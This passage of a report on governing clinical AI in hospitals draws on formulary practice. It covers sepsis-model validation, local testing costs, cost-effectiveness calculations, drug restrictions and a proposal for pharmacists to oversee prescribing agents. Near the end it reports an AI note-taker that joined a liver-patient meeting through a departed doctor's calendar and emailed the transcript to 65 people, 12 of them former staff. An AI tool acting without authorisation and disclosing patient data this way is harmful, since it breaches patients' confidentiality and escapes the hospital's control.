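| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 beat the original at every site. At 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the original's alerts were correct. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. A hospital that judged the model by its 2021 reputation would be relying on outdated information.

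Even so, 74% to 87% of alerts were false, depending on the site, and the right threshold at one hospital would have been badly wrong at another. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

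In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores from 198,494 visits against three standard definitions of sepsis. There were 2,366 cases under the strictest definition and 5,832 under the broadest, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can measure how often the model is right, and two careful hospitals could reach different answers from the same data.

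Both studies measured how well the model predicts sepsis. Neither tested whether patients did better because of the alerts, which is what a drug committee would expect a trial to show.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most figures on this come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2024 results, from 2,253 hospitals, about half of those eligible. The questions cover predictive AI that works with the electronic record, such as risk scores, and 71% of hospitals used some. Of these, 80% had models from the company that supplies their records, which makes them more dependent on that company. About half used models from other companies, and half had built some of their own.

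The survey asks what share of its models a hospital has tested for accuracy and for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that testing means using data from the hospital or its wider health system. A small hospital could therefore report a model as tested because a larger hospital in its group did the work.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
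|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Testing has clearly become more thorough. Palmieri and colleagues, in their critique of the Joint Commission's guidance, quote figures of 61% and 44%, which are close to the 2023 results and make the present situation look worse than it is. But hospitals report these results themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and one hospital's "test" may be far more rigorous than another's. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked about AI again in its latest survey, so these figures will soon need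 updating.

In 2024, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest. Chang and colleagues also found that local testing was more common in larger hospitals and those that belong to a group. An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey found more local testing at hospitals that had high operating margins or had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The researchers suggested that other hospitals may lack the money or technical skill, underestimate the possible harm, or believe they aren't required to test.

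A local test can change a hospital's decision. Liao and colleagues report that UW Health, which tests AI tools on its own patients' data, stopped one before clinicians used it because it had not performed well enough.

### What a local test costs

The same tool can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another where the condition it detects is less common. For example, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used at a referral hospital, where 10% of patients have the condition, and at a community hospital, where 2% do.

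| | Referral hospital | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The tool is equally accurate at both hospitals. But staff at the community hospital get about six false alerts for every correct one, while staff at the referral hospital get roughly one.

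Neither hospital needs to run a test to discover this. A committee that knows how common the condition is among its patients can calculate it from published figures, just as it can scale a drug's benefit to the local stroke rate. If hospitals differed only in how common the condition is, evidence from elsewhere would be nearly as useful for AI as it is for drugs.

The Epic results show that hospitals differ in more than how common a condition is. If a committee at Michigan had taken MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity and adjusted for Michigan's higher rate of sepsis, it would have expected nearly 40% of alerts to be correct. The actual figure was 13%, because the model raised false alarms much more often at Michigan. A committee can't make the same kind of adjustment for a difference in specificity that nobody has measured.

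Measuring takes patients. Sensitivity is a share of the people who truly have the condition, so only they count towards the estimate. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs this many cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

The referral hospital finds 246 cases among about 2,460 patients. The community hospital has to check about 12,300 to find as many, and it probably sees fewer patients each year. Somebody must also establish which patients had the condition. A computer can sometimes work that out from the record, but a radiologist may have to review a scan. The hospital has to do this for each tool, and repeat it as patients and practice change.

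It could settle for less precision. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 points takes only 62 cases, or about 3,100 patients at the community hospital, but the result would not show whether the tool catches 70% of cases or 90%.

Specificity is far easier to check than sensitivity. By the same formula, a hospital needs only about 139 patients without the condition to estimate 90% specificity to within 5 points, and any hospital has plenty of those. A small hospital can therefore soon find out how many false alarms a tool will raise, but it can't easily find out how many patients the tool will miss, and a missed patient produces no alert for anyone to question.

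Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals recorded 5,832 sepsis cases on the broadest definition in five and a half months, so the group as a whole would collect 246 in about a week. Two of the nine are critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small and mostly remote hospitals. Together they saw 102 cases in 11,215 visits over the same period. At that rate they would need about 13 months to reach 246, and one of them alone might need more than two years.

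This suggests that a listing decision based on other hospitals' evidence will be less reliable for an AI tool than for a drug. Researchers have observed this for the Epic sepsis model, but it is an inference for image readers and other tools. The problem may be smaller for tools that depend less on how staff fill in the record. The arithmetic also implies that small hospitals will test least because they have the most trouble testing. The national survey supports this, although nobody has shown how much harm results.

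### Whether hospitals can share the testing

Small hospitals with too few patients to test a tool alone could test it together, or one body could test it for all of them, as Ontario did for AI scribes. *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools* (Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 articles on how hospitals should choose and run AI tools, and concluded that health care needs more data sharing. Most of the articles dealt with planning, and only six covered what to do once the results come in.

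Wong and colleagues have shown that joint testing is practical. Their four health systems ran the same analysis separately and combined only the results, so no patient data left any of them. This removes one of the main obstacles, since hospitals are reluctant to send out their records. Yet after testing the model on more than 227,000 visits, the researchers advise each hospital to validate it locally. They found that between 13% and 26% of alerts are likely to be correct, but a fifth hospital could not tell from this whether its own figure would fall in that range, or where.

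The Mass General Brigham study is more encouraging. At the two critical access hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92), the same as for the whole group. It ranked patients by risk about as well there as in a major teaching hospital, which the two small hospitals could not have established so quickly alone. Alerts there would still be wrong more often, because sepsis was rarer. The group had also trained the model on data from across its own hospitals, and all nine hospitals use the same record system. An independent hospital would not have these advantages.

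Sharing should work best for a tool that is identical everywhere, such as an image reader that the vendor ships in a fixed form. Version 2 of the Epic model is a harder case. Hospitals adjust it to their own patients before switching it on, so Michigan tested its own version. In this respect the model is more like a medicine mixed by each pharmacist than a factory-made tablet.

A sensible compromise would be to pool the search for missed cases, which needs many patients, and have each hospital count its own false alarms. Testers would need to publish results for each site, so that a rural hospital could look for others like itself instead of relying on an average. The FDA's draft advice to test at three or more sites would help if manufacturers released the separate results. But a small hospital would still have to trust that the tool's reported sensitivity applied to its own patients, and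 it could be far off. In the Epic study, the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

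## Reviewing cost-effectiveness

Even if a tool works on a hospital's own patients, the committee has to decide whether the benefit is worth the money. National assessors have a standard method for this, which hospital committees rarely use. The method suits drugs better than AI tools, because a hospital often pays the same for a tool no matter how many patients it helps.

### QALYs, ICERs and budget impact

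The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments for the NHS in England. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. NICE prefers to start from a short questionnaire in which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns the answers into a single score, based on how bad the general public thinks each state of health would be. Full health scores 1, so a treatment that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years yields one QALY.

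The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the price of each extra QALY:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs from new treatment − QALYs from current care)

If a treatment costs £6,000 more than current care and gives 0.3 more QALYs, its ICER is £20,000 per QALY. Economists call a treatment "dominant" if it costs less and works better, and they don't need to calculate a ratio for it.

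In 2026 NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first such change since its creation. The UK government (2026) states that it made that decision and that regulations in force since 24 March let ministers set the figure. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees normally recommend a medicine whose ICER is below the lower figure and reject one whose ICER is above the upper figure. For ICERs in between, they also consider factors such as uncertainty in the evidence.

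The new range covers only products that go through a NICE technology appraisal. These are mostly medicines, though NICE expects to appraise a few health technologies this way. The government has not decided whether the higher range will apply to NICE's other guidance on devices and software. Until it does, an AI tool that costs £32,000 per QALY could be outside the range even though a drug with the same cost per QALY is within it.

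A treatment with a low ICER can still be unaffordable. If a drug costs an extra £500 per patient and yields 0.1 QALYs, its ICER is £5,000 per QALY, but treating 100,000 patients would cost £50 million. Budget impact analysis estimates this total. El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) explain in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* that such analysis covers the financial consequences for a particular payer and leaves out the health gain.

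### What hospital committees do instead

Hospital committees mostly compare prices and budgets. The ASHP guidelines by Ciccarello and colleagues acknowledge that committees do not often use cost-effectiveness analysis, because it is complex and needs strong data. American hospitals also have no agreed figure for how much to pay for a given improvement in health. When cost decides between two equally good drugs, the guidelines recommend counting more than the purchase price, including the costs of giving the drug, monitoring patients and any longer stay in hospital. Every review should include some financial evaluation, based on the hospital's own costs because the assumptions in published studies often don't hold locally.

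Surveys from other countries are consistent with this, but they don't measure how many formulary decisions are based on an ICER. Of 48 clinical pharmacologists in Spain's health service, 26 had worked on an economic evaluation, according to *The role of Spanish clinical pharmacologists in economic evaluations of health technologies*. Only four had done a cost-utility analysis, the kind that uses QALYs. In one South African province, public hospitals of every size considered cost when choosing medicines, but *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications* describes a lack of economic expertise, at least in the largest ones.

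Comparing prices works for drugs because a committee is often choosing between two that do the same job. The alternative to a sepsis alert may be no alert, and in that case the cheapest option is always to buy nothing. To justify the purchase, the committee has to judge whether the health gain is worth the fee, the kind of analysis it has the least practice in.

### What economic evaluations of clinical AI have found

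Most published evaluations conclude that AI is good value. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, reviewed 48 evaluations from 2013 to 2023, mainly of image readers and risk scores. From the studies that used QALYs, they drew 46 main comparisons between an AI tool and an alternative. The AI saved money in 26 of these, and in another 15 it cost more but met the study's own threshold for cost-effectiveness. It was not cost-effective in four, and one comparison was inconclusive.

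The median health gain was only 0.006 QALYs per patient, or about two days in full health. At £25,000 per QALY, that is worth £150. In a quarter of the comparisons, the gain was 0.001 QALYs or less, worth at most £25 per patient. With benefits this small, a modest error in the assumed cost can reverse the result.

Several features of these studies probably make the tools look better than they are. About 84% of the analyses used models rather than measurements from trials or hospital practice. Only six of 50 allowed for clinicians ignoring the AI's advice. A tool's monetary value was also $665 lower (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157) when the study compared it with the best alternative rather than with ordinary care. Zhang and colleagues calculated this value by multiplying the QALYs gained by a threshold and subtracting the extra cost.

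Many evaluations also leave out much of what a hospital would pay. In a 2026 review, *Technological Maturity and Cost Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, only 28% of evaluations included the cost of implementing the tool and 57% the cost of running it. In a separate review of 31 radiology studies, nearly all the studies rated their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*.

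In breast screening, the NHS normally has two people read each mammogram. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* modelled replacing one of them with Mia, a tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Each reading cost £5.90 by a radiologist and £4.72 by Mia, which also had a one-off set-up cost of £35,000. Over a woman's lifetime, screening with Mia cost £4.89 less and produced 0.00011 fewer QALYs, a loss of less than an hour of full health. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the two approaches were probably equivalent.

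*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, a 2026 study of 8,039 patients with sepsis at one large hospital, found a much larger saving. After adjustment for differences between patients, admissions cost 26.1% less once the hospital had introduced the tool. The projected net benefit was about €3.55 million over five years. But costs were already falling before the tool arrived, and the immediate drop on its introduction was of borderline statistical significance. Recovery from the pandemic may account for part of the later decline. The study also valued savings at average cost, but a hospital doesn't save that much when a patient leaves a day early, because it still has to staff the ward.

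### Whether AI scribes save money or time

The same problem applies to AI scribes, whose main benefit is saving clinicians time. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a rapid review that found only six studies of scribes in real use, with sparse evidence on cost and productivity. They argue that saved time becomes a budget saving only if it changes overtime, staffing, the number of patients seen or some other resource the hospital can release. For example, a doctor who finishes notes 20 minutes earlier and goes home on time is better off, but the hospital still pays the same salary.

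The closest thing to a full account comes from a related tool that drafts nurses' handover notes. Three Taiwanese hospitals estimated that it saved 474 to 981 hours a month, for running costs of $1,871 to $2,464. That is roughly $2 to $5 per hour saved, which looks like a bargain, but the researchers did not count the value of the time as a budget saving.

Scribes also create work. At UCI Health, clinicians made 1,804 edits to the drafts from 200 consultations, about nine each, though nobody measured how long the edits took. UW Health found benefits from its scribe in a trial, but afterwards needed dashboards, weekly reviews and staff to track licences. But in a German eye department, a documentation tool made staff more efficient without a significant rise in revisions.

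The evidence so far suggests that AI scribes can save time, but it has not established that they save hospitals money. A committee could reasonably buy one to make its doctors' work more bearable, but it should then budget for the full fee.

### The same tool in two hospitals

One of the five conditions at the start of the report is about cost. A drug's cost rises with the number of patients treated, but an AI tool's may not. Suppose a tool costs a hospital £120,000 a year however much it is used, and for each eligible patient it saves £4 in other care and yields 0.0008 QALYs.

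| Invented example | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients per year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the tool | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Savings in other care | £40,000 | £8,000 |
| Net cost | £80,000 | £112,000 |
| QALYs gained | 8 | 1.6 |
| ICER | £10,000 | £70,000 |

The tool benefits each patient equally at both hospitals, but its cost per QALY is well within NICE's threshold at the large one and twice the upper limit at the small one. A committee that considered only its own hospital's budget would see a net cost in either case and might refuse the tool even at the large hospital, where it is good value.

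These numbers are somewhat unfavourable but plausible. The health gain would fall just inside the bottom quarter of results in the review by Zhang and colleagues. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* reports that a licence for one radiology AI application costs roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding deployment.

Some algebra shows why a drug behaves differently. Let F be the annual fee, N the number of patients, s the saving per patient and q the QALYs per patient. For the tool:

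ICER = (F − sN) ÷ qN = F ÷ qN − s ÷ q

As N rises, the hospital spreads the fee over more patients and the ICER falls. In the example it reaches £35,000 at 3,750 patients and £25,000 at 5,000. Above 30,000 patients the tool saves money. For a drug with a price of p per patient, the sum is:

ICER = (pN − sN) ÷ qN = (p − s) ÷ q

A drug that cost £12 per patient, with the same savings and benefits, would have an ICER of £10,000 in both hospitals, because the number of patients cancels out. A national assessor can therefore work out the ICER once and expect it to hold in hospitals of any size.

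An assessor that pooled the two hospitals' figures would find that the tool had a net cost of £192,000 for 9.6 QALYs, or £20,000 per QALY, and would recommend it. The small hospital would then spend £112,000 on 1.6 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the same money would buy about 4.5 QALYs elsewhere. If the pooled figure had been above the threshold, the assessor could have refused a tool that was cost-effective at the large hospital.

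So a single national verdict on a flat-fee tool should be wrong for some hospitals. This is an inference from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested it by comparing one tool's ICER across hospitals of different sizes. Some evidence supports this inference. Radiologists quoted in the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* say that AI tends to be cost-effective where volumes are high. Zhang and colleagues judged that only three of the 48 evaluations had results that would clearly apply to a broader or different population.

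Published evaluations can hide differences in cost between hospitals by assuming a single cost per patient. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a study of an intensive-care tool, uses the developer's estimate of about $890 per admission but acknowledges that the real cost may vary between hospitals with licensing and the number of patients. A committee should find out how many patients the estimate assumes, then recalculate the cost using its own hospital's number.

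The cost of radiologists' work also differs between hospitals. In a Swedish model of breast screening, AI's value depended on this cost because it saved radiologists work. If a clinic could send its scans to an outside company for €4.80 each, AI added €31,752 to the cost of screening but still saved €28,120 overall when cancer care was included, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

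Drugs have some of these problems too. A drug may need special equipment or trained staff, which cost more per patient in a small hospital, and its benefit depends on how ill the patients are. But for most drugs the purchase price makes up much of the cost, and that part of the cost rises with use.

### Whether a different way of paying would remove the problem

One reply is that the flat fee is at fault. If the supplier charged for each use, the tool's cost would rise with use, as a drug's does. In the example, a price of £20 per patient would bring in the same £240,000 from the two hospitals, and the ICER would be £20,000 in both. Per-use prices exist. Mia's was mostly per scan, and *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* assumed a fee of 5 Singapore dollars per scan.

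Large hospitals have little reason to agree to per-patient pricing. At £20 per patient, the large hospital in the example would pay £200,000 instead of £120,000. The radiologists quoted by RSNA advise hospitals to seek fixed prices rather than pay-per-use contracts, which is sensible only for busy departments.

Per-use pricing also doesn't remove the hospital's own costs. The hospital still has to connect the tool to its systems, test it on local patients, train staff and watch for problems. Much of this work is the same whether it has 2,000 eligible patients or 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* roughly estimates that AI for reading prostate scans costs $100,000 to $500,000 to get started, including the licence, and $20,000 to $100,000 a year for software maintenance alone. Mia's set-up cost is lower, at £35,000, but each mammogram costs only £1.18 less to read with the tool,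 so a screening service would need nearly 30,000 scans to break even on reading costs.

Alternatively, a national health service could buy the tool for all hospitals. A small hospital would then pay nothing extra for the licence, so it would only need to ask whether the benefits justify the cost of its own work. The table adds £30,000 a year for this work to the invented example.

| How hospitals pay (invented example) | ICER, large hospital | ICER, small hospital |
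|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £120,000 each | £10,000 | £70,000 |
| £20 per patient | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| £20 per patient, plus £30,000 of local work | £23,750 | £38,750 |
| Licence already paid nationally, plus £30,000 of local work | Saves money | £13,750 |

With local work included, per-use pricing narrows the gap between the hospitals but still leaves them on opposite sides of NICE's range. Under national purchase, both hospitals should use the tool, but the last row leaves out the licence, which taxpayers still have to fund. If the supplier charges the health service for each site, including the small hospital costs another £120,000 and remains poor value. National purchase solves the problem only if the supplier charges little or nothing to add a small site. The buyer has to negotiate this, but it is possible because another copy of the software costs almost nothing to make.

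England is moving towards national decisions on some tools. NICE's new National HealthTech Access Programme comes with guaranteed funding like that for medicines, and its first topics included AI for identifying prostate and breast cancer, according to NICE. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that a NICE committee recommended five AI tools for prostate cancer in draft guidance in December 2026. NICE also no longer has to find that a device saves money before recommending it, a change that NICE's *Accelerating innovation* attributes to the government's ten-year plan for the NHS. The cost per QALY is therefore more important, because NICE can now recommend a tool that adds to spending.

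An assessor could avoid much of the error by publishing a minimum number of patients with its verdict. In the flat-fee example, it might recommend the tool for hospitals with at least 5,000 eligible patients a year and advise smaller ones to share a licence or negotiate a lower price. Each hospital would only need to count its eligible patients, which is far easier than running its own economic evaluation.

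## Restrictions, exceptions and use of tools not on the list

A hospital can put a drug on its formulary and still restrict which doctors may order it and for which patients. Some hospitals keep an open formulary, which recommends certain drugs but lets doctors order others. With a closed formulary, doctors have to request any drug that isn't listed. A closed formulary is the better model for an AI list meant to prevent unsafe use, but a closed list works only if the hospital controls which AI tools its staff can access.

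### How a formulary controls daily use

A drug at the University of Toledo Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Ohio, can be listed, listed with restrictions, unlisted but available on request, or unavailable, according to the hospital's *Formulary System* (2023). The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, also has a "no buy" status for drugs with serious safety problems. GAO's *VA Drug Formulary* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, found that no drug had that status in April 2010. VA prefers to set conditions on a drug's use rather than ban it. It considered 61 drugs in 2008 and 2009, listing 11 and making the other 50 available on request. It attached restrictions or criteria for use to 25 of the 61.

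Toledo's criteria for use may require that the patient has a certain laboratory result or has already tried a preferred drug. For some drugs a doctor must consult a particular specialist service, with no right of appeal. The hospital also limits some drugs to areas where staff have the right training and can monitor patients. A pharmacist checks each order for a drug with criteria before dispensing it, unless the delay would cause immediate harm. If the patient doesn't meet the criteria, the doctor can appeal to a senior pharmacist, and then to one of three senior doctors.

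Permission can also depend on seniority. *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting*, a study from China, describes a children's hospital where any doctor can prescribe ordinary antibiotics. The hospital largely reserves a restricted group for senior doctors, and even they need approval from an expert subcommittee to prescribe the most tightly controlled antibiotics.

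Approval for one use doesn't cover every other use. UCSF's *Formulary Extensions & Changes to Existing Formulary Medications* requires a separate proposal for a new use of a listed drug. Toledo's pharmacists can treat a listed drug as unlisted if a doctor wants it for a purpose that is neither FDA-approved nor generally accepted.

A committee can also make therapeutic interchange a standing rule. If a doctor orders an unlisted drug for stomach acid, for example, the pharmacist supplies the listed drug of the same class at an equivalent dose. Nobody has to debate the switch for each patient because the committee has already decided that the two drugs are interchangeable. However, the switch can cause errors when the patient goes home.

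### Requests for unlisted drugs

When a doctor at Toledo orders an unlisted drug, the pharmacist first suggests a listed alternative. If the doctor still wants the original drug, a clinical pharmacist reviews the request within one business day. The pharmacy orders the drug immediately if it is safer and more effective for that patient and costs less than $100 for the course. Otherwise, the pharmacist discusses the request with the pharmacy director or the senior doctor in charge, and the doctor can appeal.

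VA allows 96 hours for a decision. Few prescriptions need one, since 94% of the drugs that VA dispensed in 2009 were on its formulary. But many decisions were late after more veterans began to see outside doctors at VA's expense. *Ineffective Oversight of Community Care Providers’ Special-Authorization Drug Prescribing Increased Pharmacy Workload* (2024), an audit by VA's inspector general, examined about 97,200 of these doctors' prescriptions for drugs that needed a justification. About 40% took longer than 96 hours, and those took 11 days on average.

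In about 99% of cases, the outside doctor had not sent a justification with the prescription. Doctors couldn't attach one in the electronic prescribing system, which also didn't warn them that a drug was unlisted. VA's dashboard showed only about 5% of requests running late, partly because many pharmacists measured the time from when the justification arrived. A hospital could similarly make its AI committee look quick by counting only from the day the vendor's paperwork is complete.

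Approval rates vary widely between VA hospitals. One VA pharmacy team approved 46.2% of drug requests from outside doctors and saved $515,872 in six months, according to *Value of a Pharmacy-Adjudicated Community Care Prior Authorization Drug Request Service*. Coordinating each patient's care took eight days on average.

Exceptions can become expensive. *Investigating physicians’ views on non-formulary prescribing* reports that Qatar's main hospital group spent 61.5 million riyals on unlisted drugs in 2013 and 70.6 million in the first eight months of 2016, an annual rate about 72% higher.

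### Benefits and harms of restricting drugs

The best evidence on restrictions concerns antibiotics, which hospitals restrict to slow the spread of resistant bacteria as well as to save money. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* cites research linking restrictions to a 15% increase in compliance with recommended practice. Antibiotic courses were also about two days shorter and hospital stays about one day shorter, with no sign of harm to patients. The research found the same benefits from measures that help doctors prescribe well, such as guidelines and feedback.

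Restrictions can still do harm. In intensive care, waiting for permission may delay an antibiotic that a patient needs immediately. Doctors may also switch to an unrestricted drug, which specialists call "squeezing the balloon". *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, a study from Salzburg, describes a hospital that began requiring approval for cephalosporins, a common class of antibiotics. Resistance fell in one kind of bacteria, but doctors used more carbapenems, another class, instead, and resistance in another kind of bacteria rose by 69%.

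Many hospitals avoid delays by supplying the drug first and reviewing the case later. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* found that 79% of US paediatric stewardship programmes required approval for some antibiotics, but 61% of those let doctors start a restricted drug overnight. A Spanish programme dispenses carbapenems immediately, and an expert reviews the case that day or the next working day. *Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* found that 97.9% of the Spanish programme's prescribers were satisfied with it.

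Doctors do not seem to abuse this leniency much. At a US hospital that releases restricted antibiotics provisionally, 88% of orders met its criteria, according to *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*. The figure was 72% for orders that never went beyond the provisional stage, but the researchers saw no sign of doctors exploiting the system to get extra doses.

Even where the pharmacy holds the drug, some orders do not follow the rules. Kim, Greenfield and colleagues (2023), in *Stealth Stewardship*, reviewed 179 orders for restricted antimicrobials at a US academic hospital and found no documented approval for 43 of them (24%). Many of these look more like lapses than evasion. In 20 cases the hospital's infection specialists were seeing the patient, and in 16 the doctor had continued a drug past the approved period.

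### Restrictions for AI tools

A hospital can restrict an AI tool in much the same ways. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), from the non-profit Kansas Health Institute, bases its restrictions on the risk of the task. For high-risk tasks, which involve patient care or identifiable patient information, staff may use only the tools with the strongest security. For low-risk tasks, such as checking the grammar of a document with no sensitive content, they may use any tool.

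Under the template, staff must also complete training and get written approval before using a high-risk tool, and a hospital can require that they be able to do the task without AI. If staff begin using an office tool for clinical decisions, the hospital must move it to the higher tier before anyone continues. This resembles UCSF's rule on new uses for a listed drug. But the template shows only what a hospital could require, and the institute reports no results from hospitals that have adopted it.

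Software can enforce some restrictions better than a pharmacist can. A hospital can hide a risk score in children's records, which would have prevented the error in the American Medical Association's example. Restricting a chatbot by purpose is harder, because the same text box accepts questions about grammar and about chemotherapy.

Interchange also has a rough equivalent. If someone opens an unapproved chatbot on a hospital computer, the network could redirect them to the approved one. But a pharmacist who swaps one stomach drug for another can look up the equivalent dose in a table, and no such table exists for chatbots. One chatbot might be as good as another at drafting letters but worse at suggesting diagnoses.

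The exception route is the least developed part of the model. In Kansas's template, a department that wants a high-risk tool needs four approvals, with no deadline for any of them. Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, tells staff to contact its AI advisory group with ideas for using generative AI. Both routes suit a department planning a purchase, but neither would help a doctor who wants to ask a chatbot about a rare disease tonight. The antibiotic programmes suggest that a hospital could allow provisional use, perhaps without identifying the patient, and review it the next day. This is an inference from the drug studies, and the approach would work only if the hospital knew the doctor had used the tool.

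### A proposal for pharmacists to oversee AI agents

In August 2026, staff of a hospital in Costa Rica proposed detailed restrictions for AI agents that deal with medicines. An agent can take actions, such as drafting a prescription in the patient's record, as well as answer questions. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), proposes grading each function by the harm it could do.

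| Lower-risk functions | High-risk functions |
|---|---|
| Summarising the drugs a patient has taken | Starting a treatment |
| Spotting missing monitoring or possible duplicate drugs | Changing a dose |
| Drafting information for patients | Choosing an antimicrobial |
| Suggesting questions for a clinician to consider | Substituting one drug for another, or stopping a drug |

A pharmacist would review both kinds of output, and a prescriber would also have to approve anything high-risk. Controls would be stricter still for drugs such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, and for patients such as children and pregnant women.

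Suppose an agent proposes a lower dose of a blood thinner because a patient's kidneys are failing. It would first have to show which test results it had used. If the latest kidney test was out of date, it should ask for a new one instead of recommending a dose. Once the data were complete, a pharmacist and the prescriber would each check the proposal. The hospital would then record the agent's original suggestion, the final order, who authorised it, and the software version.

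Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues accept that these systems perform well in simulations. One, AMIE, beat primary care doctors on the harder questions in a test based on the US and British national formularies. Another, MIRA, could order tests, prescribe drugs and discharge patients in a simulated record system. Evaluators flagged three of its prescriptions as duplicating another drug but judged all three reasonable. The argument for restrictions is that a sound prescription can still be wrong for a particular hospital, which may not stock the drug or may have an incomplete record of the patient's allergies.

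Of the AI proposals, this framework is the most similar to an existing drug restriction, and current P&T committees could run it. But Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it prospectively, and they warn that human review can become a formality when pharmacists lack time.

The workload could be far greater than for drugs. The US hospital with provisional approval handled about 14 orders a month for restricted antimicrobials. If an agent drafted 200 changes a day and a pharmacist spent three minutes checking each, the checks would take ten hours a day. VA's pharmacies developed backlogs when outside prescriptions rose by 64% in three years, and an agent could increase the number of proposals much faster. A hospital would probably have to limit how many proposals an agent makes, or let low-risk ones through with only spot checks.

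### Why a hospital can't control the supply of chatbots

A hospital can hold back an agent's prescription because the order passes through its own record system. A doctor can bypass that system by opening an unlisted chatbot in a browser or on a phone, without asking anybody. The third condition set out at the start of the report, that the hospital controls supply, is therefore not met.

The clearest figures on the use of unapproved tools come from government staff in Ontario, not clinicians. In October 2024 the province gave all staff access to Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website they were approved to use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff's use of generative AI websites from 22 April to 18 August 2025. Other popular sites, which the government had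 not blocked, made up the remaining 94%. Between April and August, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, 244 of which had poor security scores. Only 3% of staff had completed the optional training on using AI responsibly.

The government could see which sites staff visited but not what they typed, so the audit doesn't show how much confidential information they disclosed. Clinicians may also behave differently from these staff, since they have stricter duties of confidentiality and more to gain from a quick answer. Still, the audit shows that when one tool is approved, almost all use can still be of tools that aren't on the list.

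Listing a chatbot also requires more detail than listing a drug. Copilot Chat's data protection could lapse if Ontario's staff opened it in another browser without signing in to their work account. Health New Zealand approves the paid, enterprise version of an AI scribe called Heidi but not the free one. The free version of an AI tool may handle patients' data quite differently from the paid version, whereas a free sample of a tablet contains the same drug as a paid one. Health New Zealand also forbids staff to enter patient information into unapproved tools, which rules out using a free chatbot to write clinical notes.

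Sometimes nobody at the hospital chooses to use the tool. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It joined through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. The software transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

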